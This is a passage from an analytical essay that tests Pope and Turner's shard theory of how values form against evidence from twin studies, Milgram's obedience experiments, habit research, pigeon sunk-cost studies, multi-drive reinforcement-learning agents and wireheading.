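Schermer, Feather and colleagues (2008), in *Phenotypic, Genetic, and Environmental Properties of the Portrait Values Questionnaire*, measured how much young Australians valued universalism, or concern for all people and for nature. The correlation was 0.35 for identical twins and 0.19 for fraternal twins. So A is 2 × 0.16 = 0.32, C is 0.35 − 0.32 = 0.03 and E is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. The researchers' full statistical model gave a nearly identical heritability of 33%. This figure has no meaning for one person, so it does not imply that a third of Anna's concern for strangers comes from her genes.

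The method assumes that parents and others do not make identical twins more alike just because they know the twins are identical. Studies of parents who are mistaken about whether their twins are identical broadly support this assumption. The behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer, whom Byrnes quotes, considers it good enough as long as the estimates don't need to be precise to the second decimal place.

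### Miller's critique

In October 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that Pope and Turner had reinvented a relatively blank-slate view of human values in shard theory. He pointed out that even the most radical behaviourists accepted a few inborn reinforcers, such as sweetness, and explained everything else by learning. He thought Pope and Turner were doing the same.

Miller cited a 2015 meta-analysis of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins. The traits were 49% heritable on average, and twins' shared family environment typically had negligible effects. Personality traits are about 40% heritable, and Miller interprets them as differences in what people find rewarding, such as company for extraverts and order for conscientious people. Political, religious and moral attitudes are also moderately heritable.

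He also argued that if genes set up a reward system before birth and experience then took over, heritability should fall as people grow up. Instead, the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, and one study found that the heritability of prosocial behaviour rose between the ages of two and seven. Sexual jealousy, voting and parenting styles are heritable even though they appear years after birth. Imaging studies also find that genes influence connections throughout the cortex, where Pope and Turner assume most of the fine wiring starts out random.

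The negligible effect of the family environment may be a bigger problem for shard theory than heritability. Parents control many of a small child's rewards. If values grow out of a history of reward, being raised in the same home should make children's values more similar as adults, but it mostly doesn't.

Miller was moderately confident that some of shard theory's key assumptions conflict with this evidence, but thought that a revised version might survive.

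### Twin studies of ten basic values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values that people in many cultures recognise. He arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones, such as universalism and power, on opposite sides. His Portrait Values Questionnaire describes 40 people, such as one who likes to do things in an original way, and asks respondents how much each person is like them. Schermer, Feather and colleagues gave it to 690 twins aged 18 to 33, including 133 identical and 138 fraternal pairs.

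| Value | Correlation, identical twins | Correlation, fraternal twins | Heritability (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.44 | 0.00 | 38% (20–50%) |
| Tradition | 0.52 | 0.34 | 38% (1–62%) |
| Universalism | 0.35 | 0.19 | 33% (0–47%) |
| Security | 0.32 | 0.13 | 31% (0–44%) |
| Benevolence | 0.33 | 0.01 | 28% (4–42%) |
| Stimulation | 0.20 | 0.07 | 19% (0–33%) |
| Hedonism | 0.23 | 0.14 | 18% (0–36%) |
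| Self-direction | 0.29 | 0.22 | 15% (0–42%) |
| Power | 0.25 | 0.19 | 11% (0–39%) |
| Achievement | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0% (0–25%) |

Only the intervals for conformity, tradition and benevolence exclude zero, so a study of this size can't rule out that genes make no difference to the other seven values.

Schermer, Vernon and colleagues (2011), in *A behavior genetic study of the connection between social values and personality*, found higher heritability estimates in Ontario, from 36% for enjoyment (interval 19–51%) to 63% for prosocial values (49–73%). Their genetic analysis used 93 identical and 50 fraternal twin pairs, who ranked lists of values in order of importance. The items within each scale agreed poorly, with internal consistency between 0.17 and 0.52. Random error in a scale lowers the correlation between twins, so the correlation of 0.68 between identical twins on prosocial values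 is surprisingly high. Either the scales are more reliable than their internal consistency suggests or some of these estimates are too high.

Studies of twins alone cannot separate what parents pass on through genes from what they pass on by example and teaching. Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, therefore questioned 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11 and their parents. Averaged over eight values, heritability was 26%, or 37% after correction for measurement error. Environmental transmission from parents accounted for about 1% of the variance. Estimates for individual values, such as 47% for achievement and zero for security, differed greatly from those in the Australian study. The age difference between the two samples may explain some of this, and so may chance.

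Other results fit Miller's generalisations less well. Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam, in *Values in Middle Childhood*, found no genetic effect on openness to change among 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, a study of twins and their families, found that parents do pass on authoritarianism through the environment. Authoritarianism varied more among adults than among adolescents, but the increase came from environments that twins share, not from genes.

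*Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of values and found that identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins on most values in most studies. The statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%. That range probably makes heritability look too high, because in a small study only a large estimate reaches significance. It seems well established that genes have some influence on values, but not how much they influence any particular value.

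### How genes could affect values without encoding them

Pope replied that he was surprised to be read as a blank-slate theorist. He roughly guessed that genes explain about half the variance in a typical trait, including values. He said shard theory is mostly about how genes influence values and probably rules out only extreme genetic determinism.

Turner's example is mathematical ability, which is heritable even though ancestral humans faced little selection for it and the genome probably contains no circuit for algebra. Genes might instead affect how fast certain brain regions learn, or how neurons in them first connect. Genes can also work through the body and through the surroundings a person ends up in. Another participant in the discussion noted that playing basketball seems to be heritable largely because height is.

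The calculation for the baby and the juice pouch shows how this could work for a drive. With a reward of 1, one sip raised Anna's chance of reaching for the pouch from 50% to 73%. If a fraternal twin inherited a weaker response to sugar, so that the same sip gave a reward of 0.5, the twin's chance would rise only to 62%. An identical twin with the same experience would match Anna at 73%. The difference between Anna and her fraternal twin is genetic, even though no gene refers to pouches. With enough sips, both would reach almost every time, so a lasting difference requires something that competes with juice, such as being close to their mother.

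Before their first sip, both twins reach half the time, whatever their genes. Genetic differences in reward affect behaviour only as learning proceeds, and this is Pope's answer to the argument from age. Reward circuits also keep operating and changing throughout life. Byrnes adds that people need time to find what suits them. He imagines a sheltered child whose inherited reward function would make her receptive to authoritarianism, but who can't become an authoritarian until she hears the arguments for it, perhaps as an adult.

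The imaging results mostly concern large-scale connections, which Pope and Turner already attribute to genes. Engineers likewise choose the layout of an artificial network and then set its initial weights at random.

Miller also objected that genes don't need to "scan" an adult brain to build an adaptation, any more than they need to scan a spine, because selection keeps the variants that work. Pope agreed, but answered that an inherited circuit still has to connect to a concept the brain has learned, which limits the mechanisms selection can find. Miller thought animals respond so reliably to predators, mates and kin that the details of development can't have constrained evolution much. Turner doubted that this evidence could settle the matter, because biologists notice the adaptations that evolved and not the ones that development prevented.

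These replies answer the objection that heritability refutes shard theory. They also mean that heritability gives the theory little support, since almost any heritability estimate would be compatible with it.

The weak influence of the family is harder to explain. Byrnes suggests that parents are characters in a child's environment and not the child's trainers, because they have no direct access to the child's reward circuitry and cannot see what the child is thinking. A person's praise works only if the child's brain makes it rewarding, and children often admire slightly older children more than their parents. This is plausible, but it counts against one of Chan's nine theses, that changing the reward schedule can reliably shape a person's final values. Byrnes also cites a 2000 review by Turkheimer and Waldron, which found that measured differences in how parents, friends and teachers treated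 siblings explained almost none of the differences between the siblings. If reward history matters as much as shard theory implies, the important parts of it must be hard to measure.

### Why estimates from DNA are lower

Researchers can also look for genetic effects in DNA itself. They estimate the small correlation between a trait and each of many common one-letter differences in the genome, then add up these effects for each person to get a polygenic score. According to figures from Turkheimer that Byrnes quotes, these scores account for about 15% of the variance in educational attainment and under 5% for personality or depression, far less than twin studies suggest.

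Comparisons within families reduce some of these figures further. A variant that is common in rich families may predict education because of the family's money rather than any effect on the child. Chance largely determines which of their parents' variants each child inherits, so adjusting for the parents' DNA removes much of this effect. In one large study, this adjustment reduced the share of variance explained by the genetic score from 13% to 3% for education, but only from 34% to 28% for height. Education may be unusual, because it depends more on family background than most adult traits do.

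There is less molecular evidence on values themselves. In 2022 Miller agreed that good genome-wide studies of political, religious and moral values did not yet exist. *The genetics of neuroticism and human values* (Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues, 2016) found that a polygenic score for neuroticism was related to values in a wave-like pattern around Schwartz's circle. This fits the idea that genes influence values through temperament. For example, a person who worries easily may find safety more rewarding.

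Turkheimer regards the low DNA-based figures as a correction to the twin studies. Byrnes thinks that for personality and behaviour the gap between the two comes mostly from non-additive effects, in which the effect of one gene depends on others. In his example, a thousand variants each slightly increase thrill-seeking and another thousand each slightly weaken the bones. If sports injuries depend on the product of the two traits, a million pairs of variants contribute, and each pair has an effect far too small to detect. A polygenic score that adds up single variants misses these interactions, but identical twins share every combination.

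Fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people but only about a quarter of the pairs of those genes, so interactions between genes make them much less alike than identical twins. The Australian figures for conformity show this pattern. The correlation for identical twins was 0.44. The correlation for fraternal twins would then be at least 0.22 if all the genetic effects were additive, or about 0.11 if they all came from interactions between pairs of genes. It was 0.00, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.16, which excludes 0.22 but not 0.11. The Ontario correlations for prosocial values are similar, at 0.68 for identical twins and 0.06 for fraternal twins. These samples are small, but the pattern is what we would expect if genes affect reward and learning in many small ways that combine during development.

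### What studies within one culture cannot measure

Most twin studies compare people who grew up in the same culture, so they can't measure the effect of the culture those people share. Suppose people in two countries rate tradition on a scale, and the average is 3 in one country and 5 in the other, entirely because of culture. Within each country the variance is 1, and genes account for 40% of it. A twin study in either country would report a heritability of 40% and no effect of culture. If researchers pooled equal numbers from both, the difference between the averages would add 1 to the variance, bringing it to 2. Heritability would fall to 20%, and the environment that twins share would account for 50%.

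The German study hints at such an effect. Both parents and children rated power lowest of the eight values, and Kandler and colleagues suggest that families may teach children which values should come first. If nearly all families teach the same priorities, their teaching won't show up as a difference between families. A writer who relies on twin and adoption research concedes in *Dude, Where's My Theory of Everything?* that these methods are poorly designed to test the influence of the surrounding culture. Values can also change faster than genes. Byrnes notes that most American women stopped breastfeeding within a single generation in the mid-twentieth century.

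Culture can also inflate estimates of heritability. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* points out that if parents pass on a trait culturally in the same proportions as genes would, data from intact families cannot separate cultural from genetic transmission. Researchers then need data on adopted children or other people raised apart from their biological relatives.

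### Which versions of shard theory survive

The heritability of values rules out a version of shard theory in which everyone starts with the same reward circuitry and learns in the same way, so that only experience makes people's values differ. It is also strong evidence against a version in which genes stop mattering after birth, though Pope and Turner hold neither view. Shared family environment has weak effects, so it is doubtful that parents can reliably choose their children's adult values by controlling rewards, at least within the range of homes that researchers have studied.

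All of this evidence is compatible with a version of shard theory in which people learn their values from reward circuits that vary genetically and change with age. It is also compatible with Tooby and Cosmides's view that selection built many specialised mechanisms. Heritability cannot be used to choose between these views because it measures only differences between people. If evolution had given everyone an identical circuit for fearing death, the heritability of that fear could be zero. If people instead learned to fear death, and inherited differences in how strongly they react to pain or loss, the fear would be heritable.

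## Context, conflict between drives, and reflection

According to shard theory, a value should affect a person's choices most strongly in situations like those in which it brought reward. Heritability can't be used to test this, because the claim is about one person in different situations. In the juice calculation, one sip in the kitchen made Anna more likely to reach for a pouch there than outdoors in the pram. Her adult values should also have less influence the more her surroundings differ from those in which she learned them.

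Someone who trains a rat knows what brought it reward and where, and can predict its behaviour. That history is missing for most adult values, so Pope and Turner usually start from a familiar pattern of behaviour and suggest rewards that could have produced it. When a reader of their essay asked for falsifiable predictions, one of them answered that the theory is easiest to refute through its assumptions, for instance by showing that the brain does not do reinforcement learning. He also conceded that the theory excludes few values, because people's histories differ so much.

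### Obedience in Milgram's experiments

In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers they were helping with research on learning. An experimenter instructed each volunteer to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, rising in steps to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. In Pope and Turner's account, two learned influences compete. Most people have been rewarded for obeying parents and teachers, and also for being gentle with someone visibly upset. The volunteer's behavior should depend on how closely the situation resembles each kind of experience.

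*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 of Milgram's obedience experiments, with 740 participants in total. Overall, 43.6% of participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts, but the rate varied greatly between experiments.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else operates the switch | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Learner in another room, does not cry out | 26 of 40 (65%) |
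| Learner in another room, cries out | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Experimenter leaves and can be reached by phone | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Two other teachers refuse to continue | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Teacher chooses the level of shock | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

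We would expect these figures if two influences compete and each grows stronger with its own cues. Haslam and colleagues also found that features on the experimenter's side and features on the learner's side predicted obedience about equally well, so an account that leaves out either side is incomplete.

But *Shock Treatment* also gives an account with two competing influences. It argues that people who obey are committed followers of a cause, not blind instruments. On this view, obedience depends on how close the volunteer feels to the experimenter and to the learner. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* mentions other explanations, including a social norm against openly defying authority and a tendency to carry on with whatever one has begun. The people who proposed these explanations, including the one based on shards, already knew the results.

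Two results fit the shard account less well. If obedience grew out of experience with parents, teachers and employers, it should weaken when the setting and the person in charge look less official. Haslam and colleagues found no reliable effect of the setting. Textbooks often report one because only 19 of 40 volunteers (47.5%) obeyed fully in a dingy office in Bridgeport, compared with 26 of 40 in the equivalent version at Yale. But when Milgram repeated the Yale version with different actors, 20 of 40 obeyed. When an apparent fellow volunteer took charge, 11 of 20 still continued to the end. A defender could reply that people respond to firm instructions wherever they come from. That may be true, but the defender would be choosing the relevant cue after seeing the data.

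Many volunteers in Milgram's experiments doubted the set-up, and tape recordings show that the experimenter often departed from the script. *Manufacturing Pessimism* criticizes how Milgram assembled and presented the work but accepts it as a demonstration that situations influence people. Later work makes it hard to name a typical rate of obedience. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* reports that only 27 of about 800 volunteers refused orders to give another person real shocks.

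A sharper test would use people's histories to predict when they will disobey. For example, someone whose teachers praised pupils for arguing back should be quicker to refuse an order in a classroom than in a hospital. Milgram's records contain no data of this kind. It is also unclear how much of the tendency to obey is learned. In the discussion under Lawrence Chan's summary, Byrnes suspected that some simple inborn reactions contribute to status hierarchies, but noted that ordinary learning is enough to teach a child not to annoy someone who hits.

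### Near and distant strangers

The philosopher Peter Singer asked whether you should ruin your shoes to save a child drowning in a shallow pond. Almost everyone says yes. *Does Distance Matter?* contrasts this with the more than five million children under five who died of preventable disease in 2020, most of them far from anyone who might have paid to help. Pope and Turner's explanation is that people learn to help by helping those in front of them. Anna, for example, has comforted crying friends and seen them cheer up. The drowning child shares many features with those occasions, while a statistic about another continent shares almost none.

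But the pond differs from the statistic in more than distance. The rescuer can see the child, knows that help will work and is the only person there. In 2013 the psychologists Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann tried to separate distance from such differences. In one of their stories, a thief is about to rob someone in a public place, and two bystanders notice, one beside the victim and one on the far side. If each has to walk over to give a warning, the nearer one can do more good. Across five experiments, once they had removed differences like these, distance itself did not change how strongly people thought someone was obliged to help.

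This doesn't refute the shard account, because a brain learns from sights and sounds, not from distance itself. It also concerns what people judge to be right, which may differ from what they do. But shard theorists do have to specify which features of the nearby child matter, and the obvious candidates are that the child is vivid and identifiable. *Compassion Fade* describes an experiment in which Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked for money to treat either one sick child or eight, with the same total needed either way. People tend to report more distress and compassion for a single identified victim than for a group.

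Their donations are less predictable. *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports no difference in effect between appeals about one victim and about many. In most of the experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, identifying a child made people more emotional but not more willing to give. In one of them, a personal letter from a child's parents made people less willing to give than a description of the hospital's work did. In these studies, context seems to affect feelings more reliably than choices, and shard theory defines a value by its effect on choices.

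### The sweets aisle and the wait for money

Someone trying to eat less sugar may plan a route through the supermarket that avoids the sweets. This makes sense if their preference between sweets and health changes with their surroundings, but it is puzzling if that preference is fixed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each active shard adds to an action's score, as in Lang's version of bidding. Beside the shelf, sweets contribute 2 in favour of buying and health contributes 1 against. The gap is 1, so Anna buys 73% of the time. When she chooses a route at home, the thought of sweets contributes only 0.2 and health still contributes 1. The gap is −0.8, so she goes past the sweets 31% of the time. If she buys sweets only when she passes them, her overall chance of buying falls from 73% to 0.31 × 0.73, or 23%. Health contributes the same amount to both decisions, but it prevails more often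 at home because sweets contribute less there.

Students who avoid temptations seem to fare better than those who try to resist them. In a 2016 study by Angela Duckworth and colleagues, students asked to remove temptations from their surroundings made more progress on their study goals than students asked to use willpower. But economists have explained such precautions since the 1950s without mentioning shards, by assuming only that people expect their preferences to change.

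Choices about money show the same kind of change. Many people prefer $100 today to $120 in thirty days, yet prefer $120 in 395 days to $100 in 365. In both cases they would gain $20 by waiting thirty days. Psychologists often describe this with a hyperbolic curve,

V = A / (1 + kD),

where A is the amount, D the delay and k the person's impatience. With k at 0.01 per day, $120 in thirty days is worth 92.3, so $100 today wins. A year further off, the smaller sum is worth 21.5 and the larger 24.2, so waiting wins. A constant percentage discount per day could never produce this reversal.

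Shard theory offers a reason for the reversal that the curve describes. Past rewards mostly strengthened whatever the person did when something good was within reach, so having a reward available now is itself a powerful context. If each kind of reward has its own history, though, a person could be patient about money and impatient about cake. People differ in this way to some extent, but those who are impatient about one thing tend to be impatient about others. A person's measured impatience about money is also fairly stable, with a correlation of about 0.7 over a year. Both findings suggest a general trait as well as many separate habits.

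In 2013 Celeste Kidd, Holly Palmeri and Richard Aslin tested whether young children's recent experience with an adult affects how long they wait for a treat. The adult promised each child better art supplies, then either brought them or came back with an apology. The adult then offered the child one marshmallow now or two after a wait. Children who had received the supplies waited about twelve minutes on average, and the others about three. The experience clearly mattered, but it may have worked by changing what the children believed about the second marshmallow, and a child with fixed values would also stop waiting for a treat that probably wasn't coming.

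### Pigeons that finish what they started

People often persist with a project because of what they have already spent on it, a tendency economists call the sunk-cost effect. One possible explanation is that finishing things has been rewarded in the past, so having started becomes a context that favours continuing. However, Pope and Turner concede that an experiment on pigeons does not fit their theory.

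The difficulty shows up in *Sunk Cost*, where Pattison, Zentall and Watanabe trained pigeons to peck a green key 30 times for grain or a red key 10 times. After a bird had pecked green some of those times, they let it choose between finishing on green and switching to red. For four of the birds, the earlier pecks counted toward the 30. With 10 pecks made and 20 to go, these birds stayed with green 76.5% of the time, though red would have fed them after 10 more. With 15 and 20 pecks made, they stayed 87.8% and 95.8% of the time. When they had made none, they chose red.

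For four other birds, earlier pecks did not reduce the number still required at green, which was 10, 15, 20 or 30 at random. These birds strongly preferred red however many pecks they had already made. On average they had 18.75 pecks left at green, slightly fewer than the 20 that the first group had accepted in most of its choices. Pecking at green after an investment had led to grain for both groups, so if reward simply strengthened a tendency to carry on once started, both should have carried on.

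A more careful learning account can explain part of this. For the first group only, being partly done meant that food was closer, and the birds could have learned to respond to that. But this doesn't explain why they chose 20 more pecks over 10. *Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy* (Fujimaki and Sakagami, 2016) found the effect only in pigeons that had received food after putting work into the more demanding option, which supports an explanation based on past reward. Yet Anton Navarro and Edmund Fantino gave pigeons a history of reward that they expected to increase persistence, and those birds persisted less than birds without it. The groups were small, so the conflict may be partly due to chance. Still, it was hard to predict which histories would make the birds persist, even though the experimenters controlled their entire relevant history.

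### Habits and responses that return

The prediction does better in studies of habit. In 2011 David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave people in a cinema either fresh or week-old popcorn. Those who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much of the stale popcorn as the fresh, although they disliked it. In a meeting room, where they watched music videos, people with the same habit ate much less of the stale popcorn. An earlier study by Wood and colleagues followed students who were moving to a new university. Their habits of exercising, reading a newspaper and watching television tended to survive if the new surroundings resembled the old ones. Otherwise, what they did depended more on their intentions.

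This is close to a prediction made in advance, because the researchers knew where the habit had formed and changed only the surroundings. Whether the result concerns values is less clear. The pull of the cinema popcorn counts as a value in Pope and Turner's sense, but most people would call it a habit that no longer served anything they valued.

In more tightly controlled animal experiments, Mark Bouton and colleagues trained rats in one box either to fear a tone that preceded a shock or to press a lever for food. They then withheld the shock or food in a second box, with a different smell and floor, until the rats stopped responding. When the rats returned to the first box, the fear or lever pressing came back. The rats had evidently learned not to respond in the second box, rather than unlearning the response.

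The return of the response is strong evidence that learning can depend on context, but the details don't fit a simple version of the theory well. A rat that learns to fear a tone in one box often fears it just as much in another. The later lesson that the tone is harmless stays tied to the place where the rat learned it. Lever-pressing for food does weaken somewhat in a new box. So the influence of past reward and punishment doesn't always weaken as the context becomes less like the original, and a theory of values should explain when it does.

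Drug use may also depend on surroundings. Lee Robins found that only about 5% of American soldiers who had been addicted to heroin in Vietnam relapsed within ten months of coming home. The change of surroundings may have helped, but heroin was also more expensive and riskier to buy in the United States.

### The stability of people's values

Adults' broad priorities are fairly stable, though we might expect them to shift as people change jobs, partners and cities if values depend on reward in particular contexts. In the 1970s the psychologist Milton Rokeach had people rank lists of eighteen values, such as freedom and family security, on two occasions. The typical correlation between a person's two rankings was nearly 0.8 after several weeks and about 0.7 after more than a year. Later studies with Schwartz's ten values have also found considerable stability over several years.

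A defender can point out that the learning rule predicts some of this. In the juice calculation, the second and third rewards changed behaviour less than the first, so a tendency rewarded for thirty years should change slowly. People also keep much the same surroundings and choose new ones that suit them. In 2014, Anat Bardi and colleagues followed police recruits, university students and Poles who moved to Britain, and their results fit shard theory fairly well. In all three groups, people's values already suited the new setting soon after they entered it. Values adapted further mainly among the migrants, for whom the most had changed.

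A questionnaire that people fill in alone at a desk can show whether their answers stay stable over years, but not whether they behave consistently across situations. Their behaviour varies far more than their answers do. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in different settings. A child's honesty in one kind of test correlated only about 0.2 with honesty in another. Averages over many tests correlate better, so the children did differ in general honesty, but a single choice depended heavily on the circumstances.

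Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later found a kind of consistency that combines both results. They recorded when each child at a summer camp became aggressive. One child might regularly lash out when an adult gave a warning but not when other children teased, and another might do the opposite. These individual patterns were fairly stable. We would expect this under shard theory, but not if each child had only one general level of aggressiveness. Mischel and Shoda, however, explained the patterns by how each child interpreted situations, without reference to shards.

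Broad value rankings are harder for shard theory to explain. When Ella Daniel and colleagues asked adolescents in Israel and Germany to rate their values separately as family members, as students and as citizens, the answers differed but were still related. A person who cares about tradition at home tends to care about it elsewhere too. Either the learning behind these values generalises very widely, or something more general than a shard, such as temperament or an explicit belief about what matters, connects the contexts.

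### A separate learner for each need

Hunger, thirst and the need for company can require different actions, and a person can't take them all at once. Keeping such drives separate until it is time to act may have advantages over combining them into one overall measure of success. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), by Zack Dulberg and colleagues, reports that simulated agents with a separate learner for each need did better than agents with a single learner. The agents with separate learners explored without being told to, coped better when their environment changed, and had less trouble as the number of conflicting needs grew.

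*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, describes the basic task. An agent moves around a grid where four resources are concentrated in four different places. It sees only the nine squares around it and its four internal levels, which start at 0.5 and have a target of 5. Each level falls by 0.004 per step and rises when the agent reaches a square with the right resource. The agent has 30,000 steps to learn.

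The single learner receives one reward for reducing its total need,

r = D(before) − D(after), with D = √(Σᵢ |5 − hᵢ|⁴),

where hᵢ is the level of need i. In the other agent, each of four learners receives a reward for its own need only, for which the formula reduces to D = (5 − hᵢ)². Each learner estimates how much later reward every possible move will bring, and the agent makes the move with the highest total. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable weights, and the researchers had tuned the discount factor to suit the single learner.

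Suppose the food learner scores north at 3 and east at 1, while the water learner scores them at −1 and 2. East has the higher total, 3 to 2, so the agent goes east, and the food learner learns from what happens there even though it scored north higher. In this way, acting on one need also provides exploration for the others. In the simulations, the agent with a single learner improved as the researchers lengthened its initial period of random moves, up to 10,000 steps. The agent with four learners did at least as well as the best single-learner agent, with practically no such period.

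Halfway through another test, the researchers fixed the fourth level at 20, a value neither agent had encountered before. The agent with four learners kept its other three needs near 5, while the single learner got worse at controlling the same three needs and did not clearly recover.

The formula may be one reason. Suppose three levels are each 1 away from their targets, the fourth is exactly right, and the agent reduces one gap from 1 to 0.9. Its reward is about 0.10. If the fourth level is instead stuck at 20, which is 15 from its target, 15⁴ dominates the sum and the same improvement earns less than 0.001. A separate learner for the improved level would get 0.19 in either case. Some of the separate learners' advantage may therefore come from this way of combining needs, and a better formula might help the single learner.

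*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) cites the result as support for keeping objectives separate. It also cites evidence that individual dopamine neurons signal errors about different features rather than a single quantity. But it acknowledges that having several drives does not by itself rule out a single reward, since a fixed formula can combine the drives and the agent's state can include whatever changes their weights.

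The support for shard theory is indirect. Dulberg and colleagues built the four learners and gave each its own reward, whereas Pope and Turner's theory requires separate influences to form on their own as one brain learns. The simulations show why selection might favour inherited drives that stay separate, but not that learning would separate a desire for juice from a desire for cake.

### How one drive can change another

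People can feel torn between drives, and they can also decide that they would be better off without one and take steps to get rid of it. Pope and Turner attribute such reflection to the influence of some shards on planning.

Suppose Anna is terrified of spiders. Her fear is intense when a spider is near, but faint when she is at her desk deciding whether to visit a friend in the country. There, her affection for the friend has more influence, and her world model predicts that the fear will spoil the visit, so she books a course of treatment. Her fear does little to stop her, because past learning has shaped it to trigger flight from spiders, not plans to avoid treatment. Over many such decisions, drives that influence planning should become stronger relative to those that only trigger reactions. This could explain why people regard some of their drives as their real values and others as afflictions.

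The treatment's effect depends on context, as Bouton's work with rats would suggest. A therapist usually has the patient face spiders repeatedly until the fear subsides. In 2002 Jayson Mystkowski and colleagues treated people with a fear of spiders and tested them again later, some in the same surroundings and some in different ones. More of the fear returned in the different surroundings. Someone who knows this can plan to practise in several places, again using one learned influence to weaken another.

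One reader of Chan's summary asked why the parts most capable of acting like agents would not take over and make the rest obsolete. Another answered that the systems a person uses to make and evaluate plans are themselves made of shards, so there is no separate planner to take control. This corrects a misleading picture of planning, but it doesn't settle which influences will win. A person who wants to stop taking heroin can plan to avoid the dealer, but the craving, which the person doesn't endorse, can also produce elaborate plans for finding one. To predict whether the person will book treatment or cancel it, shard theory would need an account of how much each influence affects plans, and why.

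### Values from language, imitation and argument

Anna has never tasted dog meat, so a bad experience of eating it can't explain why the idea disgusts her. She might not feel this disgust if she had grown up in another country, so she must have learned it from other people somehow. Pope and Turner left this kind of learning out of their essay. It also matters for the role of context. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* points out that influences from a person's general ideas may make the learning of values less local than the theory supposes.

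Words alone can make people react emotionally to something. In 2001 Elizabeth Phelps and colleagues told people that they might receive a shock when a square of a certain colour appeared. Nobody received one, but the square still produced bodily signs of fear and activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in learning about threats. Shard theory can account for this if the warning changes a person's world model and an existing aversion to pain responds to the new prediction. The aversion would then extend to the square without any new reward or punishment.

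Imitation is similar. In a 1965 experiment by Albert Bandura, children watched a film of an adult attacking an inflatable doll. Those who saw the adult punished copied the attack less. When Bandura then offered rewards for reproducing it, these children could do so about as well as the others. They had learned the actions by watching, and reward affected whether they performed them. A theory in which reward builds behaviour step by step, as in the juice story, needs at least an addition to explain this. Perhaps copying admired people has often brought reward, or perhaps the inherited circuitry makes it rewarding from the start.

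Either addition leaves most of the content to culture. Two children might find their parents' approval equally rewarding, yet one might come to value piety and the other winning arguments. The reward helps explain why each child absorbs what the family admires, but their values differ because of what their families say and do. One reader of the shard theory essays went further and argued that most human values are social constructions, developed over a long time so that large groups can live together. On this view, children learn these values largely as associations between words, and inborn drives only connect those associations to experience.

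Argument can also change what people do. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer randomly assigned students in large university classes to discuss the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Among students who discussed meat, the share of campus restaurant purchases that contained it fell from 52% to 45%. The share stayed at 52% among those who discussed charity. Meat tasted the same as before, and a single class could hardly outweigh years of reward from eating it. A likely explanation is that the discussion connected lunch with a dislike of animal suffering that many students already had.

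Arguments that appeal to consistency are harder to explain in this way. Someone who starts sending money abroad because they have decided that distance makes no moral difference is helping in circumstances very unlike those in which helping brought reward. The theory then needs another learned influence, such as a dislike of contradicting oneself, that is strong enough to extend concern from the child in the pond to a child on another continent. Many people accept every step of Singer's argument but send nothing, so in them this influence is evidently too weak.

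## Whether people want reward or the things that were rewarded

People who eat stale popcorn or send money abroad may be acting on learned influences, as Pope and Turner suppose. A simpler explanation for much of the same behaviour would be that people want only reward, and have learned that popcorn and generosity tend to bring it. We can't tell from Anna's liking for almond cake which explanation is right, because she gets the reward whenever she eats the cake.

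The explanations make different predictions about wireheading, in which someone stimulates the reward signal directly instead of obtaining what normally causes it. If Anna wanted only reward, an electrode in her reward circuitry should appeal to her more than the cake, her partner and her book together. The public has known about such electrodes since the 1950s, and some people could afford the operation, yet hardly anyone seems to want it. This reluctance is the best-known evidence that people value things other than reward.

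Turner explains why people don't want an electrode that stimulates their reward circuitry by the order in which they learn things. Because reward strengthens whatever led to it, a child comes to care about dogs and friends long before she hears of such electrodes. When she does, she judges the idea by the values she already has, and rejects it because she doesn't want to become someone who cares only about the next pulse of current. This explanation holds only if she hasn't already tried the electrode. Turner accepts that an agent that hit its reward button by accident would become more likely to hit it again, and advises keeping cocaine away from children who are too young to foresee addiction.

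He also concedes that some values do aim at reward. If Anna thinks about how rewarding a pizza will be just before she eats it, credit assignment will strengthen that thought too. Turner guesses that most people would choose pleasure alone over a pizza that gave them no pleasure, unless they were really hungry. He thinks such values are strong in a few people. This is plausible, but it means that a few enthusiastic wireheaders would not refute the theory.

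Refusing the electrode is also weaker evidence than it looks. Brain surgery is dangerous, and Anna may doubt the promised bliss. She might also be choosing by forecasts of reward that are wrong. *Reward Function Design* describes learners that judge plans with a learned value function, which training shapes into an approximation of the true reward but which can differ from it in unfamiliar situations. Anna has no experience of electrodes, so her forecast could be far too low, and she would then refuse the operation even if she cared only about reward. Her refusal is evidence against the view that she knows and maximises her true future reward, but hardly any evidence against the view that she follows her forecasts of it.

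### Electrodes in rats and people

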